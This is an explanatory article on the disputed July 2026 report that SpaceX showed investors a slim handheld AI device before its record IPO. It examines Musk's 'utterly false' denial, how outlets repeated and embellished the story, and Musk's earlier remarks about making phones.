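# The disputed report that SpaceX showed investors a handheld AI device, July 2026

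## SpaceX, xAI and the June 2026 share sale

On 1 July 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, had shown investors an early model of a slim handheld AI device. Musk called the report "utterly false" the same day and gave no details. SpaceX had been a listed company for less than three weeks. If the showing took place, it was before the listing, when SpaceX was preparing to ask investors for a record sum. The device supposedly ran on technology from xAI, an AI company that SpaceX had bought that February.

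### Rockets, Starlink and phones

SpaceX was founded in 2002. It is best known for its rockets, but most of its revenue now comes from satellites. The fullest public account of the business is its prospectus, a document that describes a company's business and risks to potential buyers of its shares. In the United States, a prospectus is part of a filing called Form S-1. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 3 June, reports that the company had made about 650 orbital launches by the end of March, more than 540 of them with a rocket that had flown before. Its customers are governments and private companies. Its Dragon capsule has carried 78 people. Starship, a much larger rocket, had made 12 test flights but had not yet delivered a payload.

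Starlink is SpaceX's satellite internet service. Customers set up a small dish, which SpaceX designs itself, to connect to satellites in low orbit. At the end of March Starlink had about 10.3 million subscribers in 164 countries and other markets. By the end of June it had 12 million, according to the company's first results after the listing (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk delivers ‘totally nuts’ plan for moon robots*).

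Direct-to-cell, a separate service, is the one most relevant to the dispute. It connects ordinary phones to satellites without a dish, which helps most where there are no phone masts. SpaceX sells it as Starlink Mobile and works through mobile network operators, which are companies like Verizon or T-Mobile. In March, about 650 satellites carried the service, and some 7.4 million phones and other devices used it each month across roughly 30 countries. It handles text messages, light data and calls through apps such as WhatsApp. In 2027, SpaceX expects to start using Starship to launch satellites that can carry full broadband. All of this works with phones that people already own, so SpaceX does not need to make a phone to offer it.

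### Grok, X and the computing business

Musk started xAI in 2023. Its best-known product is Grok, a chatbot that runs on large language models of the same name, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce their own. People pay for Grok by subscription, and software developers pay to build it into their products. xAI also owns the social network X, formerly Twitter, which it bought in March 2025. SpaceX counted about 550 million monthly users across Grok and X in March 2026, of whom about 117 million used Grok's AI features.

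A third line of income has grown faster than either. xAI built very large data centres around Memphis, Tennessee, to train Grok, and now rents part of that capacity to competitors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, though either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Gerut attributes most of the AI division's second-quarter growth to such hosting deals with Google and Anthropic.

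The divisions differ widely in size, and only some make money. The 2025 figures are from the prospectus, and the last column is from Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO*.

| Division | What it sells | Revenue, 2025 | Operating result, 2025 | Revenue, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Launches, crew and cargo flights | $4.1bn | –$0.7bn | $1.0bn |
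| Connectivity | Starlink internet, direct-to-cell | $11.4bn | +$4.4bn | $4.3bn |
| AI | Grok, X, rented computing power | $3.2bn | –$6.4bn | $2.6bn |

SpaceX's accounts include a line for AI in 2025, even though SpaceX did not own xAI that year. Because Musk controlled both companies, the accountants restated the earlier years as though the two had been together.

### The merger of February 2026

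SpaceX took over xAI, including X, on 2 February 2026. Investors in xAI received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). SpaceX split each of its shares into five in May, so that fraction can't be applied directly to the June share price. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, for a combined $1.25 trillion.

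The $1.25 trillion total deserves a little caution because it is the value the companies themselves put on the deal. Neither had shares on a stock exchange, so no open market had tested the figure, and the same man controlled the buyer and the seller. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) took the separate values from people familiar with the matter, some of whom also described a memo that gave staff the combined figure.

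Musk's published case for the merger was mostly about putting data centres in orbit, but it briefly mentioned phones. The statement, quoted in Satellite Markets' *SpaceX Acquies xAI* (2026), lists "direct-to-mobile-device communications" alongside AI, rockets and space-based internet among the things the merged company would bring together.

Michael Sobel of the investment firm Scenic Management said that a "clean SpaceX IPO" would have excited everyone, but that a bundle of merged companies left people curious, mostly trusting and a bit hesitant. Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test* also cites Ali Javaheri, an analyst at PitchBook, who thought the merger turned a rocket company into something more like infrastructure with a platform on top. Both were talking about SpaceX's problem in the coming share sale, which was to persuade buyers that its profitable satellite business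 belonged with an AI business that was losing billions.

After the merger, a "SpaceX device" and an "xAI device" would come from the same company. The AI unit has changed its name twice since the dispute, to SpaceXAI in July and SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. Coverage from early July calls it xAI.

### The share sale of June 2026

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. SpaceX made its S-1 public on 20 May with the price and number of shares left blank, which Fortune (2026) describes as standard for a first filing. The amendment of 3 June listed 555,555,555 shares at $135 each. On 4 June the company opened its roadshow, the round of presentations to investors shortly before an IPO (SpaceX, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Launch of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). It confirmed the price on 11 June. Trading began on the Nasdaq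 on 12 June, and the sale closed on 15 June.

Companies usually propose a price range and set the final price after hearing from investors, but SpaceX named a single price before its roadshow started. Renaissance Capital (2026), a firm that follows IPOs, read the fixed price and the short roadshow as a possible sign that SpaceX already had large commitments from investors. If so, the company had been talking to investors well before 4 June, and "before the IPO" could refer to a period much longer than one week in June.

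SpaceX's June 2026 IPO was the largest on record. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026) reported that it raised more than double the previous record, the $29.4 billion that the oil company Saudi Aramco raised in 2019.

#### Why some sources give $75 billion and others $85.7 billion

The figures differ because of extra shares and fees. SpaceX gave its underwriters, the banks that handled the sale, a 30-day option (called a greenshoe or over-allotment option) to buy another 83,333,333 shares at the same price of $135 each. The banks used the full option, and the extra shares were part of the sale that closed on 15 June.

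| | Without the extra shares | With the extra shares |
|---|---|---|
| Shares sold | 555,555,555 | 638,888,888 |
| Gross proceeds, at $135 a share | $75.0bn | $86.25bn |
| Net proceeds, after fees and expenses | $74.4bn | $85.7bn |

The $75 billion figure is for the original sale before fees and expenses, and the $85.7 billion figure is for the enlarged sale after them. Fees and expenses are about half a billion dollars in each case, because the banks earned no commission on the extra shares.

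Careful articles disagree about how much SpaceX raised in its IPO because the company's own announcement contains an error, though a small one relative to the sums involved. *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gives $85.7 billion as "gross proceeds", but 638,888,888 shares at $135 come to $86.25 billion. The prospectus gives $85.7 billion as the net figure, which fits the arithmetic. Reuters' *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe* (2026) followed the announcement and described a rise from $75 billion to $85.7 billion, which compares a gross figure with a net one.

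#### What the company was worth

At $135 a share, SpaceX was worth about $1.77 trillion, based on the prospectus's count of 13.08 billion shares after the sale (7.38 billion Class A and 5.70 billion Class B). Some sources give about $1.7 trillion. Renaissance Capital arrived at that figure by leaving out 1.3 billion shares that Musk holds but has not yet earned. Most of those shares depend on conditions that include a Mars colony of a million people. At the close of the first day's trading, the share price was about $161 and the company was worth $2.1 trillion, according to SiliconANGLE's *After raising record $75B in IPO, Elon Musk’s SpaceX pops 20%* (2026).

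Between February and the June IPO, the company's valuation rose by a little over $500 billion from $1.25 trillion. About $75 billion of the increase was cash from new investors, and the rest came from investors valuing the same businesses more highly.

Class B shares carry ten votes each and Musk owns nearly all of them, which gave him about 82.4% of the votes after the sale. He is also chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, so any denial he makes about SpaceX comes from the person who controls it.

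### The words used for the device

A handset is a handheld phone, as opposed to the network it connects to. A prototype is an early model that a company builds to test or show an idea, without committing to sell it. A proprietary operating system is basic device software that the maker owns and uses instead of Apple's iOS or Google's Android. Snapdragon is Qualcomm's line of main chips for phones and other devices.

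SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX showed investors an AI device before IPO; Musk denies it* (2026) relays the Journal's description of an early prototype, slimmer than an iPhone, with a proprietary operating system and a Snapdragon chip. It is less clear whether "handset" is the right word for it. Rao (2026), in *Elon Musk denies reports of SpaceX building a handheld AI device*, calls it "smartphone-like", while other coverage calls it an AI device. A dedicated AI device usually means a gadget whose main purpose is access to an AI assistant, whether or not it makes phone calls.

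### The order of events

Talk of a SpaceX phone was several months old by July. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克否认SpaceX展示AI手机原型* (2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters' coverage, Musk said in January that a Starlink phone was not out of the question. In February Reuters reported that SpaceX planned a mobile device that would connect to Starlink and might compete with smartphones.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
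| 2 February | SpaceX takes over xAI, and X with it |
| February, day not given | Reuters reports plans for a mobile device that connects to Starlink |
| 20 May | SpaceX makes its S-1 public |
| 3 June | SpaceX sets the size of the sale and the $135 price |
| 4 June | The roadshow opens |
| Before the IPO, day not given | SpaceX shows investors the prototype, according to the Journal; Musk denies it |
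| 11 June | SpaceX confirms the price, and the US regulator clears the sale |
| 12 June | Trading begins on Nasdaq |
| 15 June | The sale closes, with the extra shares |
| 1 July | The Journal publishes its report, and Musk denies it |

The position of the alleged showing in the table is approximate. It belongs somewhere before the listing, possibly before the roadshow.

The Journal's report came 19 days after trading began. IPO buyers had therefore bought their shares before the public heard of the device, and the report could not have affected the IPO's price or the amount it raised. Some of the coverage obscures this timing. SiliconANGLE's article of 1 July opens by placing the showing before SpaceX's "planned" IPO, as if the IPO were still to come, and mentions only in its last paragraph that the company went public in June.

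Articles also give different dates for the denial because of time zones. X encodes the time of posting in each post's identification number, and the number in Rao's link to Musk's reply corresponds to 18:31 UTC on 1 July. That was 2:31 p.m. on Wednesday in New York, 12:01 a.m. on Thursday in India and 2:31 a.m. on Thursday in Beijing. *Report suggests SpaceX is testing a handheld AI device* (Campbell, 2026) appeared on Engadget at 20:09 UTC, and its headline included the denial by 20:23. 凤凰网 published its summary on the morning of 2 July, Beijing time, and correctly dated Musk's denial to Wednesday.

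## What the Journal reported and how other outlets repeated it

The Journal's article is behind a paywall, so most people who know the story know it from summaries. The summaries agree on the outline but differ on important details, such as whether the device worked. Almost everything other outlets have since written about the device is based on the Journal's article.

### The Journal's claims

Hall, in *Musk denies SpaceX developing AI hardware product that’s ‘slimmer than an iPhone’*, quotes the Journal's central claim that SpaceX showed a prototype to "some investors and other stakeholders" before the IPO. The Journal attributed the claim to "people familiar with the matter", who also described the design as sleek and slimmer than an iPhone. MacRumors' *Elon Musk's SpaceX Showed Off Prototype AI Device* quotes the Journal's description of the prototype as a "handset-like device designed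 to reshape how humans interact with artificial intelligence".

The sourcing for the rest is more mixed. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Investors Get Preview of Musk’s AI Handset* attributes the descriptions of the operating system and the xAI technology to only "some of the sources". The Verge's *Elon Musk denies a report about SpaceX’s AI phone prototype* says investors heard that the device would use a Snapdragon chip, which doesn't mean anyone saw one inside it. The technology site TechSpot attributes the link with Musk's "everything app" to "people familiar with the prototype". An everything app, or super-app, is a single program for messaging, making payments, ordering food and booking travel, such as WeChat in China. Musk has promoted the idea since buying Twitter in 2022.

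| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| SpaceX showed a prototype to some investors and other stakeholders | People familiar with the matter |
| The showing took place before the IPO | People familiar with the matter |
| The device was handset-like, sleek and slimmer than an iPhone | People familiar with the matter |
| It would have its own operating system and use xAI technology | Some of those people |
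| It would use a Snapdragon chip | What investors heard, according to The Verge |
| It drew on the "everything app" idea | People familiar with the prototype |
| Musk had long wanted a device that would bring together technology from Tesla, SpaceX and xAI | What some SpaceX and Tesla investors heard |
| The design could change, and the device might never go on sale | What SpaceX told investors |
| Super-apps are popular in Asia, and newcomers struggle to break into hardware | Background |

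The claims about what investors heard probably reached the Journal in the same way as the others, though they may look firmer. No slide, photograph, document or named investor appears in any of the detailed summaries. These claims are also less direct evidence about the device, because a person could accurately report that SpaceX promised a Snapdragon chip even if the object in the room had no chip.

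### Where the summaries differ

The outlets disagree most about how finished the prototype was. PYMNTS, TechSpot and eWeek's *SpaceX AI Phone?* (2026) write that it was designed to run its own operating system. MacRumors and the Apple news site AppleInsider write that it "runs" one, but AppleInsider adds that the device will "eventually" use a Snapdragon chip. If the prototype did not yet have that chip, any software it had either ran on other hardware or did not run at all.

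An early prototype can be anything from an empty case of the right size to a working device. Rao and Campbell both call the showing a demo, which suggests that somebody switched the device on. But in the sentence that Hall quotes, the Journal used the word "showed", which could equally describe an empty case. The safer reading is that investors saw an object and heard a plan for it.

The summaries also differ on the size of the audience. The Journal's sentence refers to "some investors and other stakeholders" without giving a number. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk categorically denies SpaceX is making an AI device* (2026) describes a "small group of investors", while SiliconANGLE dropped "some" and referred to investors and other stakeholders in general. "Stakeholders" is also vague and could include bankers, suppliers or business partners.

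eWeek makes the strongest claim about the everything app, reporting that the Journal's sources described a device that relies heavily on the super-app model, with one AI-driven interface replacing dozens of separate apps. PYMNTS reports only that the sources said the prototype draws on the concept. SiliconANGLE makes the connection in its own commentary. The milder versions fit better with the observation in Tom's Hardware that the Journal did not explain what the AI features were or how they would fit into the operating system. The sources seem to have described an ambition but said little about what a user would do with the device.

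"Slimmer than an iPhone" is imprecise because Apple sells iPhones of different thicknesses and the summaries do not name a model. They also give no measurements, price or launch date.

All the detailed summaries include the warnings that the project was at an early stage and might come to nothing. Given those warnings, the Journal's account could be entirely correct even if SpaceX never sells such a device. A product launch years from now would make the story easier to believe, but it would not prove that investors saw a prototype in 2026.

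### What anonymous sources can establish

The Journal's wording indicates little about the number of sources beyond the fact that "people" means at least two. If PYMNTS chose the word "some" carefully in its summary, two or more sources described the software and at least one other did not, which would make at least three. That inference is weak because it depends on a single word in a second-hand account.

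The independence of the sources matters more than their number. If five investors attended the same presentation, their accounts would be strong evidence of what SpaceX presented, but much weaker evidence that the company had a serious development programme, since all five would be relying on the same presenter. If only one investor attended and told the other four about it, the Journal would in effect have had one source.

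"Familiar with the matter" could describe an investor who held the device, an engineer who worked on it, a banker who saw it listed on an agenda or a colleague who heard about it afterwards. TechSpot's phrase, "people familiar with the prototype", suggests closer knowledge but may only be a rewording. AppleInsider called the sources "witnesses", which the Journal's quoted sentence doesn't support.

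The sources' motives are also unknown. People who attend private meetings before an IPO often have a duty to keep quiet, which is an ordinary reason to want anonymity. But many of those who could have known about the device also had money at stake. A shareholder might want the public to hear about an exciting product, while a disappointed one might want to show that SpaceX had been pitching investors a device that did not exist. Qualcomm's shares rose after the report, so some people outside SpaceX stood to gain as well. None of this is evidence that anybody lied, but readers who do not know a source's motive cannot take it into account.

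The Journal's reporters, unlike their readers, know who the sources are, can ask how each one learned of the device and can compare the answers. Getting a story like this wrong would also hurt the paper. Torres (2026), in *Elon Musk Denies SpaceX AI Phone Prototype Report*, makes this argument when she points to the Journal's record in corporate reporting. That record is a good reason to take the story seriously, but it supports the main event more than the details, because several people can confirm to a careful reporter that SpaceX showed investors a device more easily than any of them can confirm what was inside it.

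Neither SpaceX nor Qualcomm answered requests for comment, according to TechSpot, and PYMNTS also contacted SpaceX and got no reply. Their silence is little evidence either way, because companies often ignore questions about unreleased products, whether or not the questions are well founded. The anonymous testimony is reasonable evidence that SpaceX showed investors something, but weaker evidence for the reported operating system and chip.

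### Who had reporting of their own

The Gadgeteer's *Don't Call It a Phone* looked at how The Verge, Tom's Hardware, Forbes, TechCrunch and MacRumors followed up the Journal's story. None of the five confirmed that the device exists, and all of them attributed the claims to the Journal's anonymous sources. The Gadgeteer still calls these articles the outlets' "own reporting", which gives them too much credit. The outlets did add useful context, such as Tom's Hardware's discussion of the radio standards a satellite phone would need, but it has no bearing on whether SpaceX showed anybody a prototype.

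Torres, by contrast, counted the MacRumors, Engadget and TechCrunch articles as independent coverage, and took this as a sign that the Journal's reporting had probably held up under scrutiny. But MacRumors and Campbell's Engadget article both cite the Journal for their accounts of the device.

A second article supports the first only if it would have been less likely to appear had the first been wrong. This is the case when an outlet finds its own source or sees a document. But an outlet that rewrites a Journal story about Musk and the iPhone within hours would have published the same article either way, so even twenty such rewrites add no evidence beyond the Journal's own report.

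The timing at Engadget shows how little checking a quick rewrite involves. According to Campbell's update, Musk replied in the minutes after the article appeared, but he had replied more than an hour and a half before Engadget published it. This was easy to miss on a busy afternoon, and Campbell corrected the article quickly, but it is hard to describe the article as scrutiny of the Journal's sources.

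Reuters and the *Financial Times* did their own reporting on related subjects. Reuters used its own sources for a February report on a SpaceX mobile device, and TechRadar's *Is Starlink really making a phone?* quotes Reuters's claim that SpaceX had had phone plans "for years". In late June the *Financial Times* reported that Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's chief operating officer, had told investors about a possible US mobile service.

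These reports make the Journal's story more plausible because they indicate that SpaceX was interested in mobile devices and discussed mobile plans with investors, but they don't corroborate the claim that it showed investors a device. Reuters described a device built around a Starlink connection, while the Journal's account centres on AI, and they may have been reporting on different projects or different stages of one project. On 2 July, TechRepublic's *Elon Musk Denies SpaceX AI Device Report as Starlink Strategy Questions Grow* (2026) noted that no independent product documentation had surfaced.

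### How the story grew

As the story spread, writers added comparisons and guesses, some of which later reappeared as descriptions of the device. The clearest example is the comparison to the Rabbit R1, a small handheld AI gadget from 2024. On 1 July Campbell joked that the reported device could put SpaceX in the same "rarified air" as Rabbit. A day later Torres called it similar in concept to the Rabbit R1 and the Humane AI Pin, a wearable AI device. By 6 July, TechCentral.ie's *SpaceX is reportedly working on an ‘AI device’ to rival the smartphone* (2026) was describing the design itself as reminiscent of a cross between a compact smartphone and a gadget like the R1.

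TechCentral.ie credits its article to Business AM, so the comparison may have come from there. The comparison has no visible basis in the Journal's reporting. The detailed summaries that quote or paraphrase the Journal compare the device's shape only to the iPhone's.

Tesla's factories entered the story in a similar way. The Next Web's *SpaceX reportedly showed investors an AI device prototype* (2026) said that SpaceX has manufacturing expertise "through Tesla". Musk runs both companies, but SpaceX does not own Tesla and cannot simply use its production lines. TechCentral.ie went further, writing under its headline that "spare industrial capacity" would help the plan. The body of its article mentions only that SpaceX and Tesla can make hardware on a large scale, which it gives as a reason some observers find the report credible. Neither article identifies a source for any arrangement between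 the two companies. The closest claim in the Journal's account is that some investors had heard of Musk's wish to combine technology from his companies, which does not mention spare factory capacity.

The most consequential detail added by other outlets is probably a Starlink connection. In the detailed summaries, the Journal's sources do not describe a device that connects to satellites. TechSpot offers its own speculation that a device built around the network "could eventually" connect users directly, and The Next Web also treats this as a possibility. Torres credits TechCrunch with the point that a device with a Starlink connection would tie Musk's businesses together, and TechCentral.ie lists Starlink integration among the factors that would help the project. The guess is natural given what SpaceX sells, but it blurs the distinction between the Journal's AI device and the Starlink phone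 that Reuters had described in February, so readers could easily take the two reports as confirming each other.

The detailed summaries don't mention a touchscreen, a camera or the ability to make calls, though readers could easily assume that a "handset-like" device has a touchscreen.

Smaller changes affected the event itself:

- Saleem (2026), in *Elon Musk Denies SpaceX Secretly Showed Investors a Slimmer-Than-iPhone AI Device*, made the showing secret. Private meetings with investors are normal before an IPO, and the Journal's quoted sentence does not include the word.
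- TechRepublic called the story a "disputed investor-roadshow report", which pins the showing to June, although it may have been earlier. TechRepublic also dated the Journal's article to 2 July, a day late.
- TechSpot wrote that SpaceX "has begun showing" the prototype, as though the meetings were still going on.
- The Gadgeteer, otherwise one of the more careful accounts, described SpaceX as still laying the groundwork for its IPO.
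- TechCentral.ie misquoted Musk's denial as "utterly incorrect", perhaps as a result of translation.

### Headlines without "reportedly"

Some outlets kept the uncertainty in their headlines. SiliconANGLE's began with "Report:" and The Next Web's used "reportedly", and both outlets included Musk's denial. MacRumors's headline said without qualification that SpaceX "Showed Off" the device, although its article attributed the claim to the Journal and ended with the denial. The Decoder's headline, *SpaceX shows investors a slim AI smartphone prototype powered by xAI technology*, replaced "handset-like" with "smartphone" and dropped "reportedly". Its short article credited the Journal but left out Musk's denial, as did the articles in AppleInsider and TechSpot.

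Two headlines presented the prototype as a product in development. iClarified's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Develops 'Slimmer Than iPhone' AI Handset Prototype* (2026) appeared about an hour after Musk's reply. Miranda's *SpaceX prepara un rival para el iPhone impulsado por la IA* (2026) ("SpaceX is preparing an AI-powered rival to the iPhone") followed two hours later. Both outlets were more careful in their search engine summaries, where iClarified used "reportedly" and Miranda's article cited the Journal. People who saw only the headlines would have missed these qualifications.

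Musk's denial was also exaggerated. His two words addressed the Journal's report as a whole, but Tom's Hardware said in its headline that he had categorically denied that SpaceX was making an AI device with its own operating system.

### "Thinner than an iPhone" and the Tesla Pi phone

Several outlets, including Tom's Hardware, AppleInsider and The Decoder, changed the Journal's "slimmer than an iPhone" to "thinner than an iPhone". They were repeating the Journal's claim, though readers could mistake the new wording for a second description from someone else who saw the device. Any story about a handset "thinner than an iPhone" in the *International Business Times*, a news site that often covers rumours about Musk and phones, also adds no evidence unless it has a source beyond the Journal.

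The site's earlier articles had no such source. IBTimes UK's *Is A Starlink Smartphone Coming?* (2026), from February, combined the Reuters report with Musk's posts on X and talk of trademark filings. IBTimes UK's *There Is No Tesla Pi Phone* (2025) debunked the Tesla phone, but the rest of its headline suggested that Musk "could be cooking up" another phone at SpaceX. Its evidence was Shotwell's remark that SpaceX was working with chip makers to get the right chips into phones. She was referring to direct-to-cell, which is meant for existing phones, as IBTimes UK's *Tesla Pi Phone Viral Hoax Uncovered* notes.

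The "Tesla Pi phone" was a hoax that had been circulating for years before the Journal's report. *No, Elon Musk has not announced a Tesla mobile phone* (Summers, 2024), a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, found hundreds of social media posts announcing a Tesla-branded phone. It would supposedly charge itself in sunlight, connect to the internet by satellite, control the owner's car and cost $299, or $100 in some versions. Many posts included AI-generated pictures of Musk or invented quotations. Some linked to scam sites that tried to get people to download suspicious software or hand over personal information.

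Summers found no announcement on Tesla's website or its X account, and Musk had said in November of that year that there was no phone. The fact-checking site PolitiFact also rated the claim false and described the $299 phone as the latest in a series of fake Musk products. An unrelated company in Belgrade, also called Tesla, does sell mobile phones, which added to the confusion.

The Gadgeteer calls the SpaceX story "that same rumor wearing a fresh logo", meaning the Pi phone hoax. The two are similar in that both feature a Musk company competing with the iPhone, and the hoax phone was said to have Grok and Starlink built in. But the comparison is unfair to the Journal. The SpaceX story began with a credible news outlet, and Summers could find none behind the Pi phone. The hoax also included details that make a fake more convincing, such as a low price and an imminent launch, while the Journal's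 sources described an unfinished device that might never go on sale.

The hoax probably shaped how people received the report. Those who had seen years of invented Tesla phones already pictured a Musk handset with a satellite link, which may be one reason accounts of the device so readily included Starlink, though the Journal had not described it that way. Others had learned to dismiss any such story on sight. Neither reaction reflects the quality of the Journal's sources.

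### Corrections and follow-ups

Judging by later coverage, the Journal does not appear to have corrected, retracted or extended its story. In mid-November 2026, MacRumors still had its summary of the story online, with Musk's denial and no correction. MacRumors had relied heavily on the Journal, so it would have had good reason to add a note if the paper had withdrawn the report.

Torres suggested in July that whether the Journal corrected its story or stood by it would indicate how solid the sourcing was. The absence of a correction only mildly supports the report, because newspapers usually correct specific errors and Musk did not identify any. The lack of a follow-up is mild evidence against it, because a real project with many people involved might have produced more leaks. That evidence would be stronger if the project had been close to launch, but five months without a follow-up would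 not be surprising for an early prototype that SpaceX may since have dropped.

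## What Musk denied, and what he had said about phones before

Musk's only answer to the Journal was a reply on X, "Utterly false." He did not elaborate, as Reuters' *Musk denies WSJ report that SpaceX showed AI handset prototype before IPO* notes, and neither SpaceX nor Qualcomm answered reporters' questions. The Journal had made at least half a dozen separate claims, and Musk did not say which of them he was rejecting.

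The post Musk replied to might have shown what he was denying, but by noon in New York on 2 July, Rao was describing it as "now-deleted". The deletion itself means little, since people delete posts for many reasons, and a public rebuke from Musk is an obvious one. But the post's wording matters, because if it said that SpaceX was about to sell a phone, for example, Musk may have been denying something the Journal never reported. Campbell took the reply as a denial of the Journal's story, which is the natural reading, but did not quote the post.

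### The time of the reply

Musk's reply has the number 2072387552787759304, which contains the time of posting. Its last 22 binary digits only keep apart posts from the same millisecond, so dividing by 2²² (4,194,304) and dropping the remainder leaves the time. X counts that time in milliseconds from a moment in November 2010, while most computers count from the start of 1970. Converting one to the other takes three steps:

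1. 2,072,387,552,787,759,304 ÷ 4,194,304 = 494,095,695,683 milliseconds since X's starting time.
2. X's starting time is 1,288,834,974,657 milliseconds after the start of 1970. Adding the two gives 1,782,930,670,340 milliseconds, or about 1,782,930,670 seconds.
3. Midnight UTC at the start of 1 July 2026 came 1,782,864,000 seconds after the start of 1970. The difference is 66,670 seconds, which is 18 hours, 31 minutes and 10 seconds.

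Musk therefore posted the denial at 18:31 UTC on 1 July. That was mid-afternoon in New York and a little over a minute past midnight in India, so an Indian article that dates the denial to 2 July is correct.

Two later timestamps are consistent with the time calculated for Musk's post. Saleem's article embeds a post relaying the denial by Sawyer Merritt, who shares news about Musk's companies. The ID number of Merritt's post gives a time of 18:43 UTC, twelve minutes after Musk's. The article itself, which mentions the denial, is timestamped 19:54 UTC, and that time doesn't depend on X's numbering.

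### What "utterly false" could cover

Writers differed on what Musk was denying. Reuters reported that he denied SpaceX had shown investors a prototype. Merritt described his reply as a response to a report that SpaceX "has developed" one. Rao's headline was about whether SpaceX was building a handheld AI device, and Tom's Hardware concluded that the company was still not developing anything like a smartphone. Some of these claims could be false while others are true.

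| What Musk may have meant | Could the Journal's account still be right? |
|---|---|
| No such device exists, even as a prototype | No |
| A device exists, but SpaceX did not show it to investors before the IPO | No, because the central claim would be wrong |
| SpaceX showed investors a device, but the Journal got details wrong | Partly: the central claim would stand, but the chip, the software or the size might not |
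| SpaceX has no plan to sell such a device | Yes, because investors reportedly heard that it might never go on sale |

The last reading is the easiest to reconcile with the Journal's report, though the two don't match perfectly. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of the report, SpaceX designed the device as a consumer product, but a company can do that without having decided to sell it.

Musk called the story "utterly false", which in ordinary English means that its main point is wrong. The main point was that SpaceX showed investors a prototype, so on that reading Musk and the Journal contradict each other. Both could be right if Musk objected only to the Snapdragon chip, or meant that SpaceX had not yet approved a launch, but someone who meant either of those things would be unlikely to say "utterly".

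Musk and the investors could also both have been honest if the investors saw an empty case, or a model that an outside designer had made to illustrate an idea. An investor could call either one an early prototype, and Musk could still say that SpaceX had no prototype. He could have cleared this up in a sentence by saying what, if anything, investors had seen. A detailed denial would also have been better evidence, because anyone in the room could have checked it.

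### A phone as a last resort, 2022 to 2024

By then, Musk had been answering questions about phones for more than three years, and he usually didn't rule out making one. In November 2022, soon after he bought Twitter, some users worried that Apple and Google might remove it from their app stores. Musk told one of them he hoped it would not come to that, but he would make an "alternative phone" if he had no other choice.

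Musk's best-known remark about phones came at a town hall meeting in Pennsylvania on 18 October 2024, when an elderly man asked when the X phone would come. *Fact check*, by the Philippine news organisation Vera Files, quotes him more fully than most. Musk said he hoped "we don't have to make a phone", because it was a lot of work, and then said, "The idea of making a phone makes me want to die." People often quote that last sentence alone, but he qualified it by saying "if we have to make a phone, we will" (PolitiFact, 2024).

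He said much the same to the podcaster Joe Rogan in an interview that appeared on 4 November 2024. Asked about the rumours of a Tesla phone, he said, "No. We're not doing a phone," and added that they didn't want to make one unless they had to. When Rogan asked what would force them to, Musk mentioned censorship of apps, or Apple and Google acting as gatekeepers "in a really bad way", according to Asianet Newsable, which quotes the reply more fully than PolitiFact does.

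Some coverage from July 2026 dates the "want to die" remark a year too late. PYMNTS, for example, placed it in the previous October (2025), but PolitiFact quoted it in November 2024 and cited a London *Evening Standard* article about it from 22 October 2024. Musk talked to Rogan about phones again in October 2025, which may explain the confusion.

Musk made the remark about 20 months before the Journal's story appeared, when SpaceX did not yet own xAI, and he was answering a question about an ordinary phone. If he had said it in October 2025, only months before SpaceX supposedly showed investors a device, the story would seem less likely or Musk would seem more hypocritical.

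The condition Musk set in 2024 is also less remote than it sounds. Campbell points out that SpaceX has to give Apple a share of any subscription it sells through the iPhone and has to follow the rules of other companies' app stores. These terms give a company that sells Grok subscriptions an ongoing commercial reason to want its own hardware, though they are far from censorship and Musk had not cited them as a reason to build a phone.

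### The phone as a terminal for AI

By October 2025 Musk was describing phones differently, telling Rogan that people would stop having phones in the traditional sense. TechRadar quotes him as saying that what people still called a phone would be "an edge node for AI inference with some radios to connect". Inference is running a trained AI model to produce an answer, and an edge node is a device at the user's end of a network rather than in a data centre. Musk expected AI to generate whatever the user wanted to see or do, which would make today's operating systems and apps unnecessary.

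This forecast was about the whole industry, and Musk did not say that one of his companies would make such a device. He came closer on 30 January 2026, when an X user raised the idea of a Starlink phone. In a post that IBTimes UK reproduces in full, Musk replied that it was "not out of the question at some point". He said it would be "a very different device than current phones" and "optimized purely for running max performance/watt neural nets". Neural nets are the kind of program behind Grok and other AI models. Performance per watt measures how much computing a chip does per unit of power, which matters in a handheld device because the battery is small and the case gets hot.

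This is the closest Musk's public statements had come to the Journal's later description. Both involve a handheld device, mainly for AI, that SpaceX might make. But Musk's device would be built to run AI models efficiently, while the summaries of the Journal's story mention xAI technology without saying whether the models would run on the device or in a data centre. A Snapdragon, which is a standard phone chip, would also be an odd choice for something "optimized purely" for neural nets, though a sensible one for an early prototype.

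The January post makes the Journal's report more plausible because it shows that Musk had thought about such a device. It is weaker evidence that SpaceX had built one, since people usually say "at some point" about things they have not started. The post could also have influenced what the Journal's sources thought they saw, because anyone who had read it would already have had an idea of what a SpaceX handset was for.

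### The Reuters report of February 2026

Six days later, on 5 February, Joey Roulette of Reuters reported that SpaceX planned a mobile device that would connect to its Starlink satellites and could rival smartphones. Three people familiar with the plans said the company had been planning such a device for years, but its design and timing were unclear. SpaceX did not respond to a request for comment. Roulette described the device as one of several possible extensions of Starlink, along with direct-to-phone internet service and a system for tracking objects in orbit.

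Musk replied to an X user who had shared the report, "We are not developing a phone." Reuters added the denial to its story, but some sites had already published an earlier version. The copy on TechCentral, a South African news site unconnected with TechCentral.ie, includes Musk's January remark but not his denial, so its readers would have thought he had more or less confirmed the plans.

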